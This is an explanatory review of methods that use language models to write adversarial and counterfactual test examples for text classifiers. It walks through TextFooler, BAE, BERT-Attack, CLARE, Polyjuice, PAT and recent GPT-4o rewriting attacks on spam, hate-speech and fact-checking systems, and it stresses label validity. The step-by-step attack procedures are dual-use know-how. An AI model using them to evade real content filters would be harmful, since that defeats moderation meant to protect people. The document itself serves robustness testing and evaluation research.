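# Using language models to generate diverse adversarial tests for text classifiers

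## What an adversarial test example is and why language models are used to write them

A text classifier gives a piece of text one label from a fixed list. A spam filter is one example. Another is a sentiment classifier, which labels customer reviews positive or negative and should label "That cabin crew is extraordinary" positive. Developers usually train a neural network on thousands of texts that people have labelled, then test it on labelled texts not used in training. An adversarial test example is a text that someone writes or alters to make the classifier choose the wrong label, although a competent reader would choose the right one. Early methods produced these texts with fixed rules, such as swapping a word for a synonym. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write far more varied examples, but it is less certain that the tester's label is still correct for the resulting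 text.

### Why held-out accuracy can overstate performance

Held-out data are the texts that developers set aside for measurement, and accuracy is the share of them that the classifier labels correctly. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) describes a procedure in which developers tune the system on a separate development set, never look at the test set, and run one final experiment on it when every parameter is fixed. This guards against tuning to the test set, but it doesn't remove the quirks that the test set shares with the training data, since both normally come from the same source.

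The effect can be large in natural language inference, where a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) trained a small network on SNLI, a standard dataset for the task, and reached 89.4% accuracy. The same network trained on the hypotheses alone reached 61.6%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Since it had no premise to reason from, it must have relied on wording that happens to accompany each label. Researchers call such patterns shortcuts or spurious correlations. A classifier that relies on them can still score well on a held-out set that contains the same patterns. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, give dialect markers as an example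 of a feature that classifiers exploit and that makes them perform worse on data from other sources.

Average accuracy on held-out data can also hide specific failures and large differences between models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used models of the time, after training both to judge the sentiment of film reviews. On held-out sentences that contained a negation, BERT was right 91.5% of the time and RoBERTa 93.9%. On constructed sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. When neutral words separated the negation from the praise, as in "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", BERT failed 74.0% of the time and RoBERTa 30.2%.

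Those networks are old, but newer ones have the same problem. *perturber* (2026) presents twelve questions on which a harmless edit, such as a doubled space or a typo, changed a language model's answer from correct to wrong, although a separate model judged the original and edited questions equivalent in meaning. Because these cases were chosen, they show that such changes happen but not how often. Mean accuracy alone would have suggested that the edits had no effect.

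### The definition

*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) defines robustness as performance on data drawn from a different distribution than the training data. The difference may arise naturally, as when a classifier trained on film reviews is used on airline tweets, or a tester may create it by altering inputs, as with adversarial examples.

Write f for the target classifier, meaning the one under test, and x for a text with true label y. Write O for an ideal labeller that always returns the true label, a device that Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call a labelling oracle. In practice O is a group of competent readers, who sometimes disagree. A changed text x′ is an adversarial example if three conditions hold:

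1. f(x) = O(x) = y: the classifier was right about the original.
2. f(x′) ≠ O(x′): it is wrong about the changed text.
3. x′ meets every constraint the tester has stated, for instance that it means the same as x.

The original text x is the seed. A tester can also have a text written without a seed. The first condition then does not apply, and the constraints can concern only x′ itself.

None of this depends on how the classifier works internally. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) applies much the same idea to large language models used as "zero-shot" classifiers. The model receives an instruction and a text and answers in words, and a program maps the answer to a label.

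The second condition compares the classifier's answer with the true label of the *changed* text. Many attacks use a weaker check. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, write that human judgement of the text should stay the same, but their formal condition requires only that F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and that a similarity score is above a threshold. It doesn't include the true label. An example from Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, shows the problem. The seed is a positive sentence that ranks a film among an actor's "best" screen work. Replacing "best" with "top" keeps the label. Replacing it with "worst" reverses the label, so a classifier that now answers "negative" is correct, but the weaker check can still count the change as a successful attack.

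With two labels there are four possible outcomes, here for a positive seed that the classifier got right:

| True label of the changed text | Classifier's answer | Correct? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept (positive) | Kept (positive) | Yes | No failure found |
| Kept (positive) | Changed (negative) | No | Successful label-preserving attack |
| Changed (negative) | Changed (negative) | Yes | False success |
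| Changed (negative) | Kept (positive) | No | Missed change of meaning |

An attack succeeds only if the rewrite changes the classifier's answer without changing the true label. The usual statistic, the attack success rate, is the share of correctly classified seeds for which some rewrite changes the classifier's answer. It therefore counts rewrites that change the true label, such as a swap to "worst", along with those that preserve it, such as a swap to "top". Human judges in Zhou and colleagues' study rejected most of the reported successes of several well-known attacks.

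A classifier also makes an error when an edit changes a text's true label but the classifier's answer stays the same. Chen and colleagues call this an obstinate example, and they call it fickle when the answer changes but should not. In one of their examples, BERT had to judge whether two questions were duplicates. After an edit changed "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" to ask about their "sameness", BERT still answered "duplicate" with 97.6% confidence. To find such errors, a tester needs counterfactuals, which are small edits meant to change the true label.

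Leaving out tests that change the correct label can make a bad classifier look good. Chen and colleagues trained BERT on an inference task to withstand synonym swaps, and the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%. But the success rate of attacks that swapped in an antonym rose from 56% to 63%. The network had become less sensitive to words in general, including words that determine the label. A test set made only of label-preserving rewrites would have shown only the improvement.

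With three or more labels, the table doesn't cover every case. A rewrite might change the true label from positive to neutral while the classifier's answer changes to negative, which is still wrong. Comparing f(x′) with O(x′) catches this error, but checking only whether the classifier's answer changed would miss it.

### Tests made by rule

A heuristic perturbation is a change made by a fixed rule. The best-known system for swapping synonyms is TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues built to attack a classifier without seeing its internals. It needs only the classifier's answers and confidence scores, and it works in these steps:

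1. Delete each word of the seed in turn and record how far the classifier's score for the true label falls. Words with a large effect come first; very common words such as "the" drop out.
2. For the top word, collect up to 50 near neighbours in a table of word vectors, in which words of similar meaning lie close together.
3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence and discard it if a second network, which scores the similarity of whole sentences, finds that the meaning has drifted too far.
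5. If any surviving candidate changes the classifier's answer, keep the one most similar to the seed and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence most, and go on to the next word.

In one example, the attack changed the seed "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality" by replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". A reader would still call the sentence a complaint, but the classifier's label changed. On 1,000 IMDB film reviews, the attack lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing about 6% of the words, and lowered an older recurrent network's accuracy from 89.8% to 0.3%. These figures are now historical, and they rely on the automatic similarity check rather than on readers' labels.

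CheckList, a method introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, starts from a person's idea of what might go wrong. The tester lists abilities the classifier should have, such as handling negation or ignoring people's names, and writes three types of tests for each.

A *minimum functionality test* is a batch of simple sentences with known labels, most of them generated from templates. For example, the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}" can be filled with every combination of words from a list for each slot ("didn't", "can't say I"; "love", "like"; "food", "flight", "service"), and every resulting sentence is negative. The late-2019 version of Google's commercial sentiment model failed 76.4% of the cases in one such negation test.

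An *invariance test* changes a part of the input that should not affect the classifier's answer and checks that the answer stays the same. Swapping one place name for another in tweets to airlines changed the Google model's answer in 20.8% of cases.

A *directional expectation test* changes the input in a way that should matter and specifies which way the answer may move. For example, adding "You are lame." or a similar insult to the end of a tweet must not make the predicted sentiment more positive. The Google model broke this rule 34.6% of the time.

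Invariance and directional tests need no labelled data, because they check a relation between two answers. The idea comes from metamorphic testing in software engineering, where testers who cannot say what the right output is can often still say how two outputs should relate. Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in *Test It Before You Trust It* and again reported a range of linguistic failures. Their examples also show that the expected relation is an assumption. In one typo test, "I'm so tired" becomes "I'm so tried" and the sentiment is supposed to stay the same, but "tried" is also a word, and a reader who saw only the second version might well be unsure of the sentiment.

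### What rules cannot reach

TextFooler replaces words one at a time, so its output keeps the seed's word order and syntax. It cannot turn the complaint about contrived situations into "Nobody in this film behaves like a person you might actually meet", which makes much the same criticism with a different subject and almost no shared vocabulary. With templates, the three short lists above give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, and longer lists would give thousands, but all of them are the same sentence with different nouns and verbs.

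A changed situation is harder still. "We asked for the bill before the main course arrived" is a bad review with no negation or negative words, so the reader has to infer the sentiment from what happened. Microsoft's sentiment team thought of a similar case when trying CheckList on its own product. The complaint in "There was no {AC}" depends on the guest having expected air conditioning. A template can express an idea like this, but someone has to think of each idea first.

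An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows how much this depends on people's effort. Eighteen practitioners each had two hours to test a classifier that detects duplicate questions. Those without help wrote 5.8 tests on average, with about 7 cases in each, and found 2.2 bugs worth investigating. Those who had the list of abilities and the template tools wrote 13.5 tests, with 198 cases in each, and found 6.2 such bugs. Some of the others picked the right concept but missed the bug because their few cases did not vary enough.

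### What a language model adds

A language model is a neural network that estimates the probability of each possible token (a word or piece of a word) given the text around it. Pretraining repeatedly adjusts the network to give higher probability to the tokens that actually occur in a very large body of text. To do this well, the network has to learn grammar, word meanings, common phrases and a good deal about ordinary situations, since all of these help predict what comes next. The body of text can be so large because no one has to label it.

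Two kinds of language model are relevant here. A *masked* model uses the words on both sides of a gap to propose words that could fill it. CheckList used one, RoBERTa, which produced "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret" for "I really {mask} the flight". All four roughly fit the gap, but "regret" reverses the sentiment, so a person had to sort the suggestions before using them. A masked model widens the choice of words for the gap but leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

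A *generative* model writes free text. It computes the probability of a passage as a product, P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁), and writes by repeatedly choosing a word and adding it to the text. Because the choice usually involves some chance, the same request can produce a different text each time. Modern models also follow instructions, so a tester can ask for the same complaint in a customer's own words, or for ten negative restaurant reviews that contain no negative adjective. A model used this way is the generator, and it can vary the length, syntax and situation of the text.

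In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) expected better paraphrasing models to allow adversarial examples that go beyond synonym swaps. A rule that changes one word can make the original label wrong in only a limited number of ways, but a language model can rewrite more of the text and may drop the one clause that made a review negative. It may also reuse a few phrasings, so a large set of examples is not necessarily diverse.

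### Four constraints on a changed text

In image recognition, an attacker can alter pixels too slightly for anyone to notice, but a reader can see any changed word in a text. The third condition of the definition must therefore specify which visible changes are acceptable. Morris and colleagues sort the possibilities into four kinds and illustrate them with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

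- **Semantics:** the meaning must survive. "A winter's day" breaks this.
- **Grammaticality:** the change must not add errors. "Shall I compares thee" breaks this.
- **Overlap:** the two texts must stay close character by character. "Sha1l i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" breaks this.
- **Non-suspicion:** a reader must not suspect tampering. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and breaks this, since "gonna" does not belong beside "thee".

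Which of these constraints apply depends on the use. Correct grammar matters to someone disguising a plagiarised essay but may not matter to a spammer. Requiring overlap with the seed suits typo attacks but makes little sense for free rewriting, which is meant to move away from the seed. In their survey of earlier attacks, Morris and colleagues list paraphrase as exempt from the overlap constraint. Enforcing constraints more strictly can also make an attack succeed far less often. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's checks to match human judgement, its success rate fell from above 80% to below 20%.

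Changing a text without changing its meaning usually preserves its label, but not always. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that distinguishes modern from Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label. A label can also stay the same when the meaning changes, as when a negative restaurant review is turned into a negative hotel review. Test examples need correct labels, even if their meaning has changed. An example has label validity if competent readers would give it the label the test expects, and naturalness if they would think a person wrote it. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) measures label validity by comparing how accurately people classify altered and original texts, and naturalness by asking whether they suspect an alteration.

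### Three purposes, three kinds of test set

People build adversarial tests for several reasons and often do not say which. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, complain that most work mixes up the roles these examples play in security, evaluation, explanation and producing training data. Evaluation alone has three purposes, and a test set that serves one can be useless for another.

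Software engineers call testing to find bugs "debug testing". The tester wants to find as many distinct failures as possible, even if the inputs that cause them are rare, so it makes sense to search hard where the classifier looks weak. The resulting test set can show that the classifier fails on particular inputs, but the failure rate mostly reflects how hard the tester searched.

The natural way to estimate how often a classifier will be wrong in use is to test it on a random sample of real inputs. If z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the estimated accuracy is the mean of z over n samples, with variance θ(1 − θ)/n, where θ is the true accuracy. For a classifier that is right 95% of the time, 200 samples give a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points but turn up only about ten failures. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) describes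 the dilemma that a test set either exposes failures and is unrepresentative, or is representative and exposes few.

Their own method, DeepEST, partly gets around this. It samples more heavily from inputs that look likely to fail, then corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling. In their experiments, it found 5 to 30 times as many errors as earlier sampling methods with test sets of the same size, and its estimates were about as precise. The correction works because every input comes from a pool of real data and the chance of drawing it is known. A generated text has no known chance of appearing in use, so the number of failures in a generated set can't be converted into an error rate.

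A test set that was built with the help of one classifier can rank it wrongly against another, which matters to a buyer choosing between them. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 models in turn to filter the easy examples out of standard test sets. On one inference dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The scores were then so close that a few answers could change the ranking, which also depended on which model had done the filtering. Models built on the same base as the filter did especially badly. Human annotators also disagreed disproportionately often on the remaining examples, so the comparison relied heavily on the most doubtful labels.

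In a starker case from the TextFooler results, Jin and colleagues gave the altered IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT to the older recurrent network, which classified 85.1% of them correctly. BERT would score zero on a test set made of those reviews, although it was slightly more accurate than the recurrent network on the unaltered ones. A fair comparison needs examples written without consulting either classifier, or an equal number written to fool each.

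## Rewriting existing examples with a language model

A seed already has a label, so the easiest way to make a new test example is to change the seed's wording and keep the label. The methods in this section range from swapping one word to rewriting the whole text. Most date from 2020 to 2023, and their success rates against BERT and older networks are out of date. Researchers still use several of them as baselines, and the newest systems share their main weakness, which is that they usually keep the seed's label without checking that it still fits the new text.

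### Replacing words in context

TextFooler takes its replacements from a fixed table of word neighbours, which ignores the rest of the sentence. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example of "The restaurant service was poor", where such a table might offer "broke" for "poor". The paper's system, also called BAE, keeps most of TextFooler's procedure but takes its candidates from BERT, used as a masked language model. BERT is more likely to suggest "terrible" here.

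One of BAE's seeds was the positive review "Our server was great and we had perfect service". The seed and final text below are real, but the scores and rejected candidates are invented to show the steps.

1. The classifier gives the seed a 0.98 probability of being positive. The program deletes one word at a time and asks again. Without "great" the score is 0.80, without "perfect" 0.88 and without "server" 0.97, so the program starts with "great".
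2. It masks that word, and BERT returns the 50 most probable words for the gap, among them "excellent", "decent", "terrible" and "there".
3. The program drops "there", which is not an adjective. A sentence encoder, the kind of similarity network that TextFooler uses, then compares every candidate sentence with the seed. Those with a similarity below 0.8 drop out, and "terrible" should be one of them.
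4. The classifier scores the sentences that remain. "Excellent" gives 0.98 and "decent" 0.67. Neither changes the answer, so the program keeps "decent", which lowers the score most.
5. It repeats the steps for "perfect". "Outstanding" brings the score to 0.46, the classifier answers "negative", and the program stops.

The result is "Our server was decent and we had outstanding service". Most readers would still call it positive, so the classifier has made an error. The search needs at most 110 queries: one for the seed, nine for the deletions and up to 50 for each of the two replaced words. It also needs the classifier's probabilities, because steps 1 and 4 depend on small changes in the score that the label alone would not show.

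Step 3 is the weak point. In "the food was good", BERT may well suggest "bad" for "good". The sentence encoder is supposed to catch this, but the two sentences share every other word. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that found the encoder insensitive to antonyms. It also shows a case in which BAE changed "some fine acting" to "some bad acting" and counted the result as a success.

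At about the same time, *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that tries to stay closer to the original word by leaving it visible to BERT. Given "I like the ___", "dog" is as good a guess as "cat", but given "I like the cat", BERT's predictions at that position lean toward words related to "cat". Leaving the words visible also saves time, because one pass through BERT gives candidates for every position. For sentiment tasks, the method then uses a dictionary to remove antonyms.

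On the same IMDB test as TextFooler, BERT-Attack lowered BERT's accuracy to 11.4%, compared with TextFooler's 13.6%. It changed 4.4% of the words and used 454 queries per review, while TextFooler used 1,134. The attack was much more effective when it changed the most influential words first. On an inference dataset, accuracy fell to 7.9% with that order, 20.2% with a random order, and 27.2% when BERT-Attack started with the least influential words.

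The BERT-Attack examples that Li and colleagues print vary in quality. In one, "I highly recommend it" becomes "I inordinately recommend it", which is odd but clearly still positive. In another, the premise "Some rooms have balconies" becomes "Many rooms have balconies", and the hypothesis is that all of the rooms have them. The dataset's label is "contradiction", and the classifier's answer changed to "neutral". But if many rooms have balconies, it's possible that all of them do, so "neutral" is defensible. An antonym dictionary can't filter out this substitution, because "some" and "many" aren't antonyms.

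### Inserting and merging words

BAE can also insert a word by putting a mask beside an existing word and filling it. Insertions changed the positive sentence "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", and BERT's answer changed to negative even though two of the three new words are praise. On a set of short film reviews, 24.3% of the test sentences fooled BERT when BAE could either replace or insert at each position, but not when it could only replace.

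CLARE, the system that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, introduced, adds a third edit. It can replace a word, insert one, or merge two neighbouring words into one, as when "New York" becomes "York". Write x for the seed, y for its label and x_z for the text with word z in the gap. CLARE accepts z only if

p(z | the text around the gap) > k and sim(x, x_z) > ℓ,

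where p comes from a masked language model and sim from a sentence encoder. Among the accepted words, it picks the one that gives the lowest p_f(y | x_z), the target classifier's probability for the original label. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) gives CLARE's thresholds as k = 0.005 and ℓ = 0.7. A word therefore needs only a half-percent chance of filling the gap.

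CLARE finds the best edit at every position before applying any, then applies the most damaging edits first until the classifier's prediction changes. BERT-Attack chooses a position first and only then considers replacements for it. When Li and colleagues limited CLARE to replacements, it still succeeded slightly more often than BERT-Attack (66.7% against 63.4%), which they attribute to this difference in order.

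The main test of CLARE used 1,000 news items that a BERT classifier had to sort into four topics. CLARE succeeded on 79.1% of them and changed 6.1% of the words, while TextFooler succeeded on 56.1% and changed 23.3%. Without the threshold k, CLARE's success rate rose to 95.7%, but the texts became much less fluent and their average similarity to the seeds fell from 0.76 to 0.61. Success rates are therefore hard to interpret unless the thresholds are reported with them.

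CLARE often changes facts. In a technology story about delivering "live television" to mobile phones, it changed the phrase to "cable television", and the classifier then labeled the story as business. The edit changed the story's meaning but not its topic, so the test is valid for a topic classifier, but it wouldn't be for a fact-checking classifier.

A generator may also be a poor choice for attacking a classifier built on the same base model. On the short film reviews, BAE's replacements lowered BERT's accuracy to 44.1%, while TextFooler's lowered it to 30.7%. Against an older recurrent network, the two were about equally effective. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that BERT's replacement words don't change BERT's own internal representations very much. The evidence is thin, since CLARE did almost as well with BERT as with other masked models, but using a different model family takes little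 extra work.

### Adding whole phrases

*AdvExpander* (2020) presents a system that keeps every word of the seed and inserts modifiers several words long. A parser first finds the parts of the sentence that can take a modifier. For example, "most people" can become "most people in the neighborhood" or "most people whom I interviewed". A small generative network, trained on a corpus of about a billion words, generates the modifiers, and the program searches for those that lower the classifier's confidence. The search requires the classifier's confidence scores and up to 240 queries for a short text or 400 for a film review.

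Adding a modifier can narrow a claim. If "most people" in a premise becomes "most people whom I interviewed", the premise no longer entails a hypothesis about most people in general. When two texts match in meaning, AdvExpander therefore expands only the phrases they share and adds the same modifier to both.

AdvExpander lowered BERT's accuracy on the SNLI inference dataset from 90.7% to 27.2%. TextFooler lowered it further, but the two methods found different failures. The clearest evidence comes from a task in which BERT had to detect duplicate questions. TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which both replace words with synonyms, lowered its accuracy to 38.1% and 36.6% respectively. When a success by either method counted, accuracy fell only a little further, to 32.8%. Combining BERT-Attack with AdvExpander, which makes a different kind of edit, lowered it to 22.7%.

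Defences against word swaps did not carry over to AdvExpander either. One network was trained with a method that guarantees some robustness to synonym swaps. On film reviews, it was more accurate than an ordinary network under TextFooler (10.0% against 0.4%) but less accurate under AdvExpander (6.6% against 10.9%).

### Changing an attribute that should not matter

A review can be rewritten to describe a different product without changing its sentiment. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) built a generator on this idea in *CAT-Gen*. The tester chooses an attribute that should be irrelevant to the label, here the product category, and supplies a second dataset with every text labelled by category. The researchers used ten categories of Amazon reviews, with 60,000 reviews in each to train a category classifier, and balanced the reviews by sentiment so that category would not predict sentiment.

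The generator is a pair of recurrent networks. The first turns a review into a vector, and the second writes a review from that vector and a code for the category. They first learn to copy reviews. Then the researchers change the code and train the writing network until the category classifier accepts its output as belonging to the new category. To attack a target classifier, the program rewrites the seed for every other category and keeps the version with the largest loss:

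a* = argmax over a′ ≠ a of −log p(y | s_a′),

where a is the seed's category, s_a′ is the seed rewritten for category a′, and y is the seed's sentiment. The formula uses the classifier's probabilities, but with ten categories the search takes only nine queries.

CAT-Gen's outputs differed much more from their seeds than those of TextFooler, which swaps individual words. BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, was 38.8 between CAT-Gen's outputs and their seeds, compared with 68.9 for TextFooler. Wang and colleagues call this diversity, but the score does not show whether CAT-Gen's outputs differ from one another.

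Changing a review's category also changed other parts of its content. A negative review of a book "lacking in good directions" became a kitchen review that was "covered in good directions", and the classifier labeled it positive, which was arguably correct. Another output praises a phone case and then mentions being "tired of the same old kindle". The evaluation used the seed's label as the correct one for every output and measured overlap and fluency automatically.

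This makes the study's most interesting result hard to interpret. The researchers collected 1,000 successful attacks on one sentiment classifier, then retrained the same network from scratch. The retrained network got only 49.3% of them right, compared with 84.7% of TextFooler's examples. CAT-Gen may have found weaknesses that persist across training runs. But wrong labels would produce the same pattern, because if a rewrite has become negative while the test still expects "positive", a good classifier will "fail" on it however often it is retrained.

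A current chat model can make the same kind of change from a plain instruction, without a second dataset. The tester still has to be right that the changed attribute doesn't affect the label. For example, "heavy" is a complaint about a laptop but may be praise for a frying pan, so changing the product from one to the other can change the label even if all the evaluative language stays the same.

### Choosing the kind of edit

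*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) lets the tester directly control the type of change. It is a version of GPT-2, an early generative model, trained on pairs of sentences in which one is an edited version of the other. The tester supplies a sentence and a control code, which is a keyword for the type of edit, and can put a blank where the edit should go. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists eight codes. The table applies them to an invented seed, "All three rooms were better than the lobby", which a hotel's sentiment classifier should label as positive about the rooms.

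| Code | Possible output | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The three rooms were no better than the lobby | Probably negative |
| Quantifier | One of the three rooms was better than the lobby | Unclear |
| Lexical (swap a word) | All three rooms were worse than the lobby | Negative |
| Resemantic (swap a phrase) | All three rooms were better than nothing | Unclear |
| Insert | All three rooms on our floor were better than the lobby | Positive |
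| Delete | All three rooms were better | Positive |
| Restructure | Compared with the lobby, all three rooms were better | Positive |
| Shuffle | The lobby was better than all three rooms | Negative |

The code fixes the type of edit but not its effect on the label. A lexical edit could just as easily have produced "nicer", which keeps the label. *AutoCAD* (2022) also notes that Polyjuice does not target any particular label, so people must label what it writes. This labeling is Polyjuice's main drawback, but not targeting a label lets it find both fickle and obstinate examples.

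Polyjuice rewrites examples without access to the classifier. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains that the tester then runs the classifier on the outputs and keeps those that change its prediction most. In an experiment, participants could not predict how a classifier would behave on such examples, which suggests that the selected edits exposed behaviour its users would not expect. The tester can also use the same set of outputs to test several classifiers if they skip the selection step.

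Researchers disagree somewhat about how widely the method applies. Wu and colleagues call it general-purpose. *TIGTEC* (2023) objects that the generator has to learn from existing pairs of original and edited texts, which many classification tasks lack. The edits do transfer between tasks, since negating a sentence is the same operation in any of them. But a generator trained on everyday sentences is not especially likely to make the edits that matter for, say, sorting insurance claims.

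*Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) used Polyjuice to change references to a sensitive attribute, a personal characteristic of the kind that fairness tests examine. The researchers generated 16 candidates for each input. Polyjuice chose where to edit in eight of them, and in the other eight, the researchers replaced the words that referred to the attribute with a blank for Polyjuice to fill. A filter ranked the candidates and passed the best one to human raters. If no candidate was valid, the researchers ran the generator again, up to five times. They also had to delete the marker words "BLANK" or "EMPTY" from some outputs.

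### Rewriting by prompt

*A Prompting-based Approach for Adversarial Example Generation and Robustness Enhancement* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses a prompt, which is text that a language model reads before it writes, to influence BERT's choice of words. The method, PAT, randomly masks 15% of the words in a seed and puts a sentence with the opposite judgement in front, such as "It is a bad movie" before a positive review. BERT fills the gaps based on both texts, with a dictionary used to block antonyms, and the program then removes the added sentence. PAT makes 50 masked versions of each seed in one batch and runs the classifier only at the end, to find which versions it gets wrong.

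On 200 film-review sentences, PAT succeeded against BERT 43.0% of the time and TextFooler 48.4%, with TextFooler limited to five candidates per word. About half of PAT's successes were on seeds where TextFooler had failed. In one, PAT changed "the little surprises" to "of little surprises", a substitution that no list of synonyms would contain. On long IMDB reviews, PAT succeeded only 30.3% of the time, compared with 82.6% for TextFooler, probably because the one sentence PAT adds at the start has little influence on words much later in the review. Replacing that sentence with others of similar meaning lowered PAT's success rate on the short reviews to as little as 34.6%.

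PAT's typical error is to produce text that doesn't make sense. For example, it changed "A man is riding a motorcycle" to "A young, riding a motorcycle", and "fleshed out" to "thinking going". In a second version of PAT, GPT-2 continues the seed with a new sentence before the masking starts. This gives more variety but can also add a new opinion. One negative review ended by saying it was hard to think of "a better way to like it", the meaning of which is unclear.

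LLM-Attack (Wang et al., 2023) uses a chat model more cautiously. It ranks words by influence as before, then prompts the model for 15 synonyms that would keep the sentence's meaning and grammar. It never changes names or pronouns. Like BERT-Attack, it needs the classifier's scores and changes only single words, so it adds little variety.

LLM-Attack's success rates against BERT, on 500 texts from each of three review datasets, were 25.5%, 53.7% and 42.3%. TextFooler's were 89.8%, 98.7% and 94.9%, but LLM-Attack worked under stricter constraints on acceptable changes. Under the same constraints, TextFooler fell to 31.4%, 76.0% and 66.2%, and BAE to 16.2%, 36.4% and 21.4%, so most of the original gap between LLM-Attack and TextFooler came from the constraints. TextFooler still succeeded more often than LLM-Attack, though the two human evaluators agreed with the expected label less often on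 its texts. LLM-Attack's typical fault is a near-synonym that doesn't fit, as in "you'll be advantaged with some fine acting".

Systems from 2025 and 2026 let the model rewrite the entire text. Two studies used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have replaced, and needed only the classifier's final answer. In *From Insight to Exploit*, the rewriting model received feedback after each failure, for up to eight rounds, while another model checked that the rewrite was similar to the seed. The tasks were detecting spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false political statements. When GPT-4o was also the classifier, the method succeeded on 47% to 97% of the correctly classified seeds, depending on the dataset. An earlier method that gave a model fixed instructions to add typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase succeeded at most 1.2% of the time. Small edits that fooled BERT had little effect on GPT-4o.

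The high success rates greatly overstate how often the classifiers were wrong. The researchers read the rewrites and found that hateful and toxic comments had often become less aggressive, that spam had often lost its links and phone numbers, and that some false statements had gained fictional settings. If a rewrite removes the insult from a comment, a classifier that now calls it acceptable may be right. The highest success rate, 97%, was on hate speech, where softening the text is an easy way to change the classifier's label.

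*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems that look up evidence and judge whether a political claim is true. The study drew 500 claims from a public dataset and allowed ten queries per claim. One model rewrote the claim, and a second revised the first one's instructions after each failure. Success rates were 20% to 40% on the three modern systems and 97% on an older one that relied on keyword matching. Without the second model, the rates on the modern systems were still 15% to 36%.

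Word-level attacks, including CLARE and TextFooler, reached at most 3.9% on the modern systems. These attacks need scores that the systems don't return, so Bethany and colleagues had to run them against a stand-in classifier, which they acknowledge put the attacks at a disadvantage. The comparison shows that word-level methods are of little use to a tester who sees only a system's answers, not its scores, but it doesn't separate the benefit of free rewriting from the benefit of access to the real target.

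Two automatic similarity scores and a check by GPT-4o were meant to ensure that each rewritten claim kept its original meaning. People helped to set the thresholds, using 200 other pairs, but nobody checked the final rewrites. Successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals and contained more words like "reportedly" and "might". Such words can change whether a claim is true. "The senator reportedly took the money" can be true when "The senator took the money" is false, so some of the fact-checker's recorded errors may be correct answers to a different claim.

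### When a rewrite can keep the seed's label

A rewrite can safely keep its seed's label if it changes nothing that the label depends on, and what the label depends on varies by task. Topic labels stay correct after most changes of detail, as in the live and cable television example. Two-way sentiment labels stay correct after a change of product or a slightly weaker adjective. Replacing "great" with "decent" kept the restaurant review positive, but it might lower the label by a star if the labels were star ratings. In natural language inference, changing a single quantifier or modifier can change the answer. In human checks of BERT-Attack, accuracy fell by 6 percentage points on film reviews and by 20 on inference. Fact-checking labels are at least as sensitive to small edits, and toxicity labels depend partly on tone, which paraphrasing tends to soften.

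People should therefore relabel rewrites for inference, fact-checking and toxicity, and counterfactuals for any task. Inherited labels also carry over any errors in the original labels. When Li and colleagues asked people to label unaltered news items from CLARE's test set, the answers matched the dataset's labels only 71% of the time, partly because topics such as business and technology overlap.

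Even a low rate of label changes can spoil a test set, because the search selects for them. Suppose that a generator rewrites 1,000 seeds in a two-label task and changes the true label of 50. A classifier that is right 95% of the time in both groups will change its answer correctly on about 48 of those 50 and wrongly on about 48 of the other 950. All of these changed answers look like successful attacks, so about half of the apparent successes have a bad label, although only 5% of the rewrites do. For a classifier that is right 99% of the time, the share is about five in six. Unchecked successes are therefore less reliable evidence of errors when the classifier is more accurate, and anyone who can check only some of the examples should start with the successes.

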